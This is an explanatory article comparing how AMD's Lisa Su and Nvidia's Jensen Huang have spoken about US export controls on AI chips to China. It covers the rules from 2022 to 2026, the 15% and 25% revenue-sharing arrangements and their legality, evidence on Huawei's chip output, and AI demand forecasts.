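# Lisa Su and Jensen Huang on AI and China: how their public positions compare

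## The two companies, the export rules and the argument over them

Lisa Su and Jensen Huang run AMD and Nvidia, the two best-known American designers of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Since 2022 the US government has limited what both companies may sell to China, and both chief executives have had to discuss those limits with investors, reporters and officials. Huang has attacked the limits at length. Su has mostly said that AMD will comply and look for business within them. It is less clear whether they disagree about policy or run different businesses and describe them in different tones.

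Su is an electrical engineer born in Taiwan, where AMD has most of its chips made. Robison (2022), in *‘It’s like running a different company every two years’*, described AMD as on the verge of bankruptcy when Su took charge in 2014. Its stock market value rose from about $2 billion then to $93 billion by October 2022.

Huang, also born in Taiwan, co-founded Nvidia in 1993. His parents sent him to the United States at nine, he told the Senate Banking Committee in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), and he washed dishes at a Denny's in Oregon in high school. The company began with graphics chips for PC games and turned to AI after 2012, when researchers in Toronto used its chips for a breakthrough in image recognition, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Huang resigned as chief executive in the autumn of 2026 and was back in the post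 by the end of November.

### Accelerators, licences and ordinary processors

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models. It performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of what an AI model needs, while an ordinary processor (CPU) is built to run any program and carries out only a few instructions at a time. Nvidia developed its accelerators from its graphics processors (GPUs), and AMD sells its accelerators under the name Instinct. Few companies can manufacture such chips, and each chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data, which are also in short supply.

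Export controls forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. For chips, the Commerce Department publishes a performance threshold. A company can usually sell chips below the threshold freely, but it must apply for permission to supply chips above it to a named customer or country. Officials can approve the application, attach conditions or refuse. If they are instructed to apply a "presumption of denial", nearly every application fails, while case-by-case review makes approval possible. The dispute also involves the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US technology only under licence, and diversion, which means rerouting controlled chips to a forbidden buyer, often through a third country.

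The thresholds cover accelerators, but CPUs for laptops and ordinary servers fall well below them, so AMD can keep selling those CPUs to most Chinese customers whatever happens to its Instinct accelerators. In October 2022 China accounted for 25% of AMD's business, Fortune reported, when AMD sold few accelerators anywhere. Nvidia had less other business to rely on. Data-centre chips brought in $4.28 billion of the $7.1 billion in quarterly revenue it reported in May 2023, and their share was rising.

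### The rules from 2022 to early 2025

The first restriction came in a 2022 letter, in which the US government told Nvidia to stop selling some of its chips to China for fear that they would reach the Chinese military. General rules followed on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips and the machines that make them. An accelerator needed a licence if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved) and links to other chips carrying at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so the company slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the processing speed the same, and sold the result in China as the A800.

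In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that route by dropping the condition about links. A high processing score alone now triggered the licence requirement, and a new measure of processing power per unit of chip area covered smaller chips that a buyer might wire together in bulk. Nvidia could no longer sell the A800 in China without a licence. Nvidia and AMD then designed weaker accelerators, the H20 and the MI308, to fit the new limits. Nvidia cut most of the H20's processing power but kept its fast memory, which made it more useful for running finished models than for training them. In December 2024 the department also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China.

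The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the "AI diffusion" rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and China remained shut out. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but it had already tightened controls on China in April by requiring licences for the H20 and MI308. That requirement led by August to a deal for the companies to share revenue from the chips with the government.

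### What Su and Huang said

Four days after the October 2022 rules, Alan Murray, then Fortune's chief executive, asked Su about them at one of the magazine's conferences. On the most advanced products, she said, "there are national security interests, and we totally get that." She said China was a big market and would remain one, and that this "just needs to be navigated." Asked whether the controls would hurt AMD, she said, "In the short term, probably not a lot." Murray noted that she avoided criticising the rules. Her calm had a commercial basis, given what AMD then sold in China, so it is hard to tell how much of it reflected conviction.

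Huang's best-known early warning came in May 2023, in an interview with the Financial Times. He said the controls left American companies with "our hands tied behind our back" and that losing the Chinese trade would do them "enormous damage" (Gordon, 2023, *Nvidia surges past $900B market value after forecast surprise*). If China could not buy from the United States, he said, "they'll just build it themselves." He also said Nvidia had no contingency for losing that market, according to the Washington Examiner's *US-China chip war risks ‘enormous damage’ to tech industry, Nvidia CEO says* (2023). On the same day, Nvidia forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, more than 50% above what analysts expected. The damage he described had not yet happened, and demand elsewhere was more than making up for China.

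Both executives also cited the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Su saw it as a sensible response to fragile supply chains, including the risk of a war over Taiwan. Huang used it to argue against the export controls, saying that without Chinese demand "no one is going to need American fabs" (chip factories).

By August 2023 Su's and Huang's commercial plans looked similar, although Huang was denouncing the export rules and Su had declined to criticise them. Silicon Republic's *AMD bets on AI chips amid 94pc profit plunge* reported that Su told investors AMD would comply fully but saw "an opportunity to develop product for our customer set in China". Tech Monitor pointed out that Nvidia was already selling pared-down chips of this kind.

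### Huang's case against strict controls

Huang's argument has several steps, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that Chinese buyers will keep building AI without American chips. He said in Taipei in May 2025 that they "will use the second-best", according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang criticizes US curbs on AI chip sales* (2025). The obvious supplier is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group that makes Ascend accelerators.

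Those orders then pay for better chips. Semafor reported Huang as saying that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development" and that "the export control was a failure." According to Quartz, he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% when the Biden administration began to 50% by May 2025. These are Huang's own figures. The fall fits his account, but a ban on a company's best products would lower its share whether or not its rivals improved.

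The third link is software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving their code to another company's chips takes work, which keeps customers loyal. Huang reasons that once Chinese developers have done that work for Ascend, they have little reason to return to Nvidia, and others can adopt their tools. The last link is that if the rest of the world builds on Chinese chips and software, the United States loses influence over how AI develops. Huang praised the withdrawal of the diffusion rule on these grounds, saying that America should "maximize AI diffusion" if it wanted others to build on its technology.

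Nvidia would profit from every policy this argument supports. That is a reason to check each step of the argument, but it does not make any step false.

### The case for keeping them

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is among the best-known defenders of the opposite view. In this view, China has talented researchers and plenty of electricity but mainly lacks computing power, which depends on the quality and number of chips it can get. Controls on chip sales limit what China can import, and controls on chipmaking machines limit the replacements it can make. An American chip sold to China therefore adds to a scarce supply, even if it also takes an order away from Huawei.

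The H200, a stronger Nvidia accelerator than the H20, became a test case for this argument when the US agreed in December 2025 to license it for sale to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American computing advantage to between 6.7 times and 1.2 times. It added that when supplies are tight, H200s for China use memory and factory capacity that could go into newer chips for American buyers.

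The strongest reply is that a shortage lasting three or four years matters a great deal if those years decide who leads in AI, but the industry China builds in response may matter more if the contest lasts decades.

### The evidence on Huawei

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the equipment inside could draw, which came to 286 megawatts across four buildings, one of them not yet running. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips the site uses, and calculated that its capacity was equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator that began shipping in 2022. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus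 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest.

The 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If the Colossus figure is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of that total, which is a large gap even at the top of the range. But this compares only two sites, and nobody saw the chips. The gap in national capacity is smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. Those figures measure electricity for all kinds of computing, and a megawatt of Huawei's chips does much less AI work than a megawatt of Nvidia's.

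Production figures show the shortage better than any single campus does. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. The gap is probably wider in practice than on paper because Huawei's software is less mature. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of the study, Somala and Bye (2026) judged Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

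The case for export controls has also been overstated. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that even if Huawei's output rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold rise would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output, and a hundredfold rise would fall short only if Nvidia's own production grew nearly eightfold in the meantime.

The second link in Huang's argument, from "Huawei earns more" to "Huawei catches up", looks weak for this decade. Huawei is held back in 2026 by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which more orders from Chinese customers cannot quickly fix. Much of its recent production used foreign parts that it had stockpiled or smuggled, and with Chinese-made HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Yet Huawei's unit output is nearly doubling in a year, and guaranteed customers give Chinese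 memory makers a reason to expand. Huawei's memory and manufacturing troubles come largely from the controls on machines and components, which would remain in force if Washington let Nvidia sell more chips. Its weakness is therefore good evidence that those controls work, but does not settle whether the ban on finished accelerators is wise.

Huang's third link has better support. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, announced in September 2026 that it was building programming tools for Ascend with Huawei, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). In December it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, Huawei's newest accelerator. The system already handles substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours,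 requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (fragments of text) of input, and answers typically began after 277 milliseconds.

That is a commercial service with real users, so Chinese chips are no longer just a fallback for demonstrations. The reported speeds make the chips look somewhat better than they are. Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) noted that the system had 97.2% of the input stored from earlier work and did not need to process it again. DeepSeek has also not published every component of the service. The same code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek has made itself less dependent on American software without abandoning it, and it is unclear from this move how much of the push came from US controls and how much from Beijing's own wish for self-sufficiency.

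Running a model on Ascend also doesn't show that Huawei's chips can train one. Training is harder to adapt to unfamiliar hardware, and Epoch AI has argued that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for it when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. But Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told Science and Technology Daily that moving everyday traffic to domestic chips could free high-end ones for developing the next models. If he is right, Huawei can ease China's shortage of chips for developing frontier models before its own chips are good enough for that work.

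## From the April 2025 licence requirement to the revenue-sharing deal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The same requirement applied to AMD's MI308. In 2022 AMD had sold so few accelerators that Su had little reason to object. This time the requirement cost both companies money, so their chief executives' statements are easier to compare.

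### What the licence requirement cost

The new requirement targeted the fast memory that Nvidia had kept in the H20. NVIDIA (2025) told investors that it covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read stored data), its speed of connection to other chips, or a combination of the two. Officials said they imposed it because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It was unclear how many licences, if any, the government would grant, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The government did not grant any licences until August.

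The companies reported two kinds of loss. A charge is the value a company writes off for chips it holds, or parts it has promised to buy, that it no longer expects to use. Lost revenue is the sales it would otherwise have made. The two overlap, so adding them together overstates the total loss.

Nvidia first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. NVIDIA (2025) recorded a smaller charge of $4.5 billion in its 28 May results because it had found other uses for some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. The last two figures add up to the $10.5 billion that Sternlicht (2025) reported for the half-year in *Nvidia’s CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion*. Huang had put the lost revenue at about $15 billion the week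 before.

AMD's estimate was more accurate. In May it forecast a charge of about $800 million (AMD, 2025), and in August it recorded that amount (AMD, 2025). It also projected that it would lose about $700 million in revenue in the second quarter and $1.5 billion over the year, according to Fortune's profile *Lisa Su*.

| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Charge first announced | up to $5.5 billion | up to $800 million |
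| Charge recorded | $4.5 billion | about $800 million |
| Charge as a share of that quarter's revenue | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Operating result in that quarter | profit of $21.6 billion | loss of $134 million |
| Sales the company expected to lose in its mid-2025 quarter | about $8 billion | about $700 million |

The two charges were almost exactly the same size relative to revenue. AMD's did more harm to its results, since without it the company would have made an operating profit of roughly $670 million. Nvidia lost a larger share of its sales, about 15% of what it would have expected in the next quarter, compared with about 9% at AMD. Nvidia therefore had more to gain from a change of policy, but AMD was hurt too, so a lack of harm cannot explain Su's milder tone that spring.

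### Su and Huang in May 2025

Huang spoke first, telling CNBC on 6 May that China's AI market would probably reach $50 billion in two or three years, and that it would be "a tremendous loss not to address it as an American company" (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang warns of a ‘tremendous loss’*). He added that selling there would create American jobs.

Su told CNBC the next day that there "should be a balance" between export controls for national security and "the widest possible adoption of our technology", according to Shilov's *After projecting losses of $1.5 billion, AMD CEO Lisa Su calls for*. She too said that wide adoption was good for American jobs. Shilov thought her message was similar to Huang's.

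On 8 May Su testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. *Testimony for the Record* (Su, 2025) lists five national priorities, with export policy last, after faster innovation, open standards, domestic manufacturing and talent. She wrote that if "international partners" could not get American platforms, they would adopt alternatives "that may be less advanced today but will mature over time." Her example of a policy to handle with care was the AI diffusion rule, which the administration was about to withdraw. She did not mention China in the written testimony.

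*Senate Hearing 119-143* records Su's answers to the senators. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked each witness whether America or China was winning in AI. Su said that America led in chips but that China was "certainly catching up", because even without the best chips "you can get a lot done." She asked for export rules that were "simple, easy to follow, easy to enforce". She also said that allies, "in the very broadest sense", should get American technology with suitable controls.

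Su's views were typical of the industry. At the same hearing, Brad Smith of Microsoft asked the administration to drop the diffusion rule's numerical caps and keep its security standards. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, agreed with Su's point about buyers turning to other suppliers.

Her written answers after the hearing were even more cautious. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, asked what she considered the greatest national security threat from China's use of AI. Su replied that AMD was not in a position to identify or rank such threats. She instead described the company's compliance work, saying that AMD reviewed every order, screened prospective customers against sanctions lists and collected sales records on indirect buyers.

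Huang criticised the policy itself. At the Computex trade show in Taipei on 21 May, a reporter asked whether it upset him. He said it did not, but that the policy was wrong, according to the partial transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He cited the fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as evidence, and added that the company also had to sell weaker chips there at lower prices. He also said at the event that "the export control was a failure".

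Reporters disagreed about which control he meant. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) took the remark as an attack on the diffusion rule, a Biden policy that Trump had just dropped. OODA Loop's *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang condemns US chip curbs on China*, a summary of a Financial Times report, described him as criticising successive administrations, including for the H20 decision. The transcript supports the second reading. Huang had just been talking about the H20 write-off, which resulted from a Trump administration decision. The diffusion rule never took effect, so it cannot have caused the fall in Nvidia's share.

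The confusion suited Huang, who was careful about whom he named. On Nvidia's earnings call a week later, he said US policy rested on the assumption that China could not make AI chips, and called that assumption "clearly wrong". Sternlicht noticed that Huang left Trump out of the criticism, then praised him by name minutes later for withdrawing the diffusion rule.

Huang's timing for a $50 billion Chinese market also shifted during May. On 6 May he said the market would reach that size in two or three years. At Computex he guessed it would do so the following year. On the earnings call he spoke of a "$50 billion China market" that was already "effectively closed to U.S. industry", as quoted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*.

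Su and Huang differed in tone but made the same argument, that rival chips will improve if customers cannot get American ones. Su told the senators that "usage really spurs innovation". Huang wanted China's developers to work on Nvidia's systems "or at least on American technology", according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025). They also agreed that China was close behind. At the end of April, Huang had told reporters in Washington that it was "right behind us", according to Fortune.

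Su applied the argument mainly to partner countries, where the security risk is smaller, while Huang applied it to China itself. But if rival chips improve with use, they should improve fastest in the largest market closed to American suppliers, so Su's premises partly support Huang's conclusion. She could consistently accept the premises but not the conclusion if she held that the security risk in China outweighs the benefit of adoption. Her word "balance" is compatible with that view, but she did not say where the balance should fall.

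### The August deal

The administration changed course in July. Nvidia said officials had assured it that it would get licences for the H20, and AMD expected its applications for the MI308 to move forward. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the change with an argument close to Huang's, that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to keep them dependent on American technology while holding back its best chips. Sales did not restart at once, and on 5 August AMD left the MI308 out of its revenue forecast because the government was still reviewing its applications.

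Huang met Trump at the White House the next day. The Commerce Department then began issuing H20 licences, and on 10 August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. Trump told reporters on 11 August that he had asked Huang for 20% and Huang had talked him down to 15%.

The government put very little of this in writing. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% or more of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring the payment. The company warned that such a demand could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay.

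A hypothetical company that sells a chip for $100 and spends $40 making it earns a gross profit of $60. Because the government's share comes out of revenue, a 15% rate would take $15, or a quarter of that profit, and a 25% rate would take $25, or more than two-fifths. To earn $60 again, the company would have to raise its price to about $118 at the 15% rate or $133 at the 25% rate, which would make Chinese chips more attractive.

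If a company has already written off the stock, it has recorded the $40 cost as a loss. A $100 sale then leaves $85 after the government's 15% share, and nearly all of that is new profit. Both companies had written off stock that spring, which made the 15% share easier to accept than it looks.

### Whether the deal was legal

The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo and not with the services exporters used. A charge set as a percentage of revenue has the same defect, since it rises with the value of sales.

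The government could argue that the companies had agreed to pay, which would make the arrangement a bargain rather than a tax, but that is harder to argue when the companies need its permission to trade. A more promising argument is that chips made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China are not exported "from any State", though this would not cover chips that pass through the United States.

A separate objection is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The law makes no exception for applicants who agree to pay. Officials could argue that the payment was tied to later sales rather than to the application, but Trump had made that argument harder by describing the payment as the price of his approval.

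In public, the administration mostly defended the policy and put off the legal questions. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics. Trump called the H20 obsolete and said the country deserved something for allowing its export. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, suggested that the arrangement could be a model for other industries. Members of Congress from both parties objected on security grounds, since a payment does not make a dangerous chip safer and gives the government a financial reason to approve it. The companies had the clearest standing to sue, but they risked losing their licences if they did.

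### How the companies responded

Nvidia responded mildly, saying it followed the rules the US government set and hoped they would let America compete in China. Su had been saying much the same about compliance since 2022. Huang had spent May attacking the controls, but he had bargained over this payment himself and had little reason to denounce it.

Su also stayed on good terms with the administration. A week after a visit to the White House, she told Fox Business in *Tech titan says Trump administration 'really proactive' on keeping American AI leadership* that China was an important market, but that chips also mattered for national security and "it is very much a balance." On 4 December, at a WIRED event in San Francisco, she said that AMD had licences to ship some MI308s to China and was ready to pay the 15% if it shipped them.

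Four months after the deal, the US government had collected little or nothing from it, in large part because of Chinese regulators. They summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. By late August Nvidia had shipped no H20s under the new licences. Its H20 sales in the quarter to October were about $50 million. If all those chips had gone to China, the government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

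In October Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. By then American rules only partly explained the loss. He had acknowledged this possibility at Computex, where he said his Chinese competitors "would love for us never to go back to China", according to BNN Bloomberg.

### The H200 and the 25% share

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. The newer Blackwell and Rubin generations would stay off limits. He said the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel.

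This was a much larger concession than the one in August. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, and more than three times the level at which the 2022 rules began to require a licence. But five days before the announcement, Huang told reporters in Washington that he had no idea whether Beijing would accept the H200, though he was sure it would refuse a degraded version.

The method of collection changed along with the rate. The chips would travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, be charged a 25% import duty on arrival, and then go on to China. Trump imposed the duty by proclamation in January 2026, with exemptions for chips that stay in the country for uses such as American data centres. The route through the United States had a legal purpose, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows duties on imports. The duty also gave the government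 a written rule, which the August deal had lacked. Opponents could still argue that a duty that falls mainly on chips bound for other countries is in effect an export tax, and bringing the chips through the United States weakens the defence that they were never exported from an American state.

Nvidia welcomed the decision, saying that offering the H200 to customers vetted by the Commerce Department "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America". Su had used similar language in May. She had stated AMD's position at the WIRED event four days before the decision, when the rate was still 15%. The MI325X, a stronger AMD accelerator than the MI308, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, according to the Miami Herald.

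## AI demand and two approaches to China, January to early November 2026

Throughout 2026, Su and Huang both said that customers wanted more AI computing than the industry could supply. A company that can sell every chip elsewhere loses less, at least for now, when it cannot sell in China.

### How big a market each expects

Su's forecast covers sales of the kinds of chips AMD makes, while Huang's headline forecast covers all AI infrastructure, including buildings, power and cooling as well as chips.

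| Date of forecast | Who | What it counts | Target year | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Su | AI accelerators for data centres | 2028 | over $500 billion |
| August 2025 | Huang | all AI infrastructure | end of the decade | $3–4 trillion |
| August 2025 | Huang | Nvidia's opportunity in China | 2025 | $50 billion |
| November 2025 | Su | data-centre accelerators, CPUs and networking chips | 2030 | $1 trillion |
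| July 2026 | Su | AI accelerators | 2030 | $1.4 trillion |
| July 2026 | Su | data-centre CPUs | 2030 | $220 billion |
| July 2026 | Su | all computing markets in which AMD competes | 2030 | over $2 trillion |

Su's market estimates rose quickly. In November 2025 she expected accelerators, CPUs and networking chips together to reach $1 trillion. Eight months later she expected accelerators alone to reach $1.4 trillion in 2030, according to 证券时报's *AMD预计2030年AI加速器市场规模将达1.4万亿美元*. That estimate assumes 45% annual growth from 2025, according to 金融界's *AMD预计2030年AI加速器市场规模达1.4万亿美元，发布多款数据中心新品，披露AI合作进展* (2026). This implies a 2025 market of about $220 billion.

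AMD's forecast for the server CPU market nearly doubled in three months, from more than $120 billion to $220 billion by 2030. AMD's reason was that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) create a great deal of work for ordinary processors (Wang, 2026, *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030*). AMD is strong in those processors, so this part of the forecast favours its own business in a way that Huang's does not.

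Huang gave his trillion-dollar forecast on Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call, where he also said that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 to $60 billion, of which Nvidia receives about $35 billion. If that ratio holds, his forecast implies roughly $1.8 to $2.8 trillion for the sort of equipment Nvidia sells. Su's total of more than $2 trillion falls within that range, but the comparison works only if Huang meant spending per year. His wording was imprecise, though Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, called the figure annual that November.

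Huang estimated that $50 billion was available in China "if we were able to address it with competitive products" (Fortune, 2025), so the figure was for what Nvidia might sell without the controls.

Revenue has so far grown faster than the older forecasts predicted. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier. AMD's data-centre revenue in its third quarter was $8.5 billion, up 97%. At that pace the two companies would take in about $464 billion a year, close to what Su predicted in June 2025 for the whole accelerator market in 2028. The comparison is inexact because the revenue includes CPUs and networking and leaves out other companies' accelerators.

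Sales of accelerators and data-centre CPUs would have to grow by about 35% a year from that level to reach Su's combined $1.6 trillion in 2030. That is much slower than either company's data-centre business grew in 2026, but growth at that rate would have to continue for four years without a serious pause in customers' spending.

### The charge of a bubble

Sceptics argue that AI developers spend far more on computing than they earn, that investors cover the difference, and that orders will fall sharply if investors lose patience. Huang responded to talk of a bubble on Nvidia's earnings call in November 2025, saying "we see something very different". In the results published that day, he said demand for computing was "accelerating and compounding" for both training and running models (NVIDIA (2025)).

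By August 2026, Huang had a fuller answer. In Nvidia's results (NVIDIA, 2026), he said that AI was now doing useful work and its output was profitable, so "compute is revenue". He added that a single AI lab had driven the construction boom a year earlier, but several were now expanding at once. Nvidia had forecast 70% growth for the following year, and Huang said that without supply limits it "would be a lot higher", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

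Su had also rejected the idea of a bubble, at the WIRED event in December 2025. Her supply plans are better evidence of her confidence than her forecasts are, because AMD has to spend money on them. On 6 October 2026 she told reporters in Taipei that AMD had raised its supply during the year and would "substantially increase" it in 2027. She said the company was planning three to five years ahead and needed more advanced manufacturing capacity (AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026)). She met the chip manufacturer TSMC and the electronics assembler Foxconn, then went to Seoul to see SK Hynix and Samsung about memory, which she described as "overall supply-constrained" (MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026)).

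An index of American-listed chip stocks lost about a third of its value in August and began to recover only in late September. On 5 November, after Democrats won control of Congress, AMD's shares fell 17% in a day amid fears of AI regulation and a slowdown in data-centre building. "The market can be short-sighted, but it is what it is," Su said in an interview that day. She argued that more computing makes a company better at solving problems, so it is right to invest before demand arrives.

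Ehsan (2026), in *AMD's Lisa Su Says the Market Is Being "Short-Sighted" About AI*, discussed her remarks alongside AMD's guidance from two days earlier. The company had reported record quarterly revenue of $13.38 billion, up 45%, and forecast about $17 billion for the next quarter and growth of more than 80% in 2027. Su told analysts that demand exceeded supply. Ehsan pointed out that the guidance depends on customers' plans, which they can cut. AMD's inventory had also grown by 35%, which is sensible preparation for the expected orders but would be expensive if they did not come.

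Neither executive fully answers the sceptics' point about money. Chip revenue doesn't show whether customers will earn enough to keep buying, and chipmakers have themselves become investors in the boom. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares and other equity in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It also announced partnerships with firms such as BlackRock and Goldman Sachs to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. In October 2025, AMD granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price as OpenAI deployed AMD's chips.

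Such arrangements can be sound, but they make part of the demand depend on the suppliers' willingness to finance it. In the quarter to July, the amount customers owed Nvidia rose by $22 billion, while its quarterly revenue rose by about $15 billion. Large orders late in the quarter could explain the difference, so it is weak evidence of trouble by itself.

### Chips licensed and chips delivered

The AI boom continued almost without China. In August Nvidia forecast $108 billion of revenue for the following quarter, assuming none would come from AI computing chips sold to Chinese data centres. Huang could still argue that Nvidia was losing developers who might never return. The immediate financial loss was harder to establish, because a manufacturer short of capacity can often use what it would have reserved for one customer to supply another.

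By then, Washington had made sales possible in return for its 25% share. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the January rule in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule opened case-by-case review and attached security requirements.

From December 2025 to May 2026, US officials licensed the export to China of about 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to send, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records described in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) put the exact total at 879,868 and confirmed that it covered both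 the H200 and the MI325X.

The volume requested was slightly more than the three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' warning about Chinese computing power, and the volume licensed was less than a third of that. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said the approvals were "not that many" and took the ratio of about one in four as a sign that officials were not approving everything.

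EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records marked the chips "Approved, not shipped", a status that dated from 11 May. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that companies the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China. The four named buyers account for 31% of the licensed total, but a licence does not prove delivery, so their share of the chips that arrived could be quite different.

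H200 deliveries to China began late. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress on 14 July that Chinese firms had bought some H200s but that there had been "very few shipments", according to the FDD brief *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). FDD, a Washington think tank, regards even those sales as a serious risk. Nvidia's first H200 shipments made up less than 1% of its $89 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. On 17 November, after Huang's resignation, Kress said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the following quarter but that the shipments had since stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

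Those two quarters add up to $3.3 billion at most. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, that would be about 130,000 H200s, or 15% of the 879,000 chips licensed by May. The true number depends on the price, but at any plausible price it would be far below the number licensed.

Much of the shortfall occurred because Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since the stored chips would be worth $15 billion at the same assumed price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales to China, or the estimate is too high.

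### What the market shares measure

Huang said in 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had effectively fallen to zero, as he had said the previous October. The research firm IDC put AMD's share at 4%. AMD may therefore have overtaken Nvidia in accelerators in China for a time, but this compares Huang's own figure with an outside estimate. Reuters, which reported both figures, did not say what period the 4% covered or whether it measured units or revenue.

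After the autumn sales, "effectively zero" also no longer described Nvidia's business in China. If the Chinese market was worth $50 billion a year, as Huang had estimated, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in one quarter was close to a fifth of the market for that quarter. That level of sales would not last because shipments had halted.

Accelerator market shares also leave out a lot of Nvidia's business with Chinese customers. Customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue, Inquisitr reported. That is roughly $11 billion of the $115.8 billion in revenue for the October quarter, and licensed chips account for only $2.4 billion of it. The rest could include graphics cards for games, networking equipment, and chips for data centres that Chinese companies use abroad.

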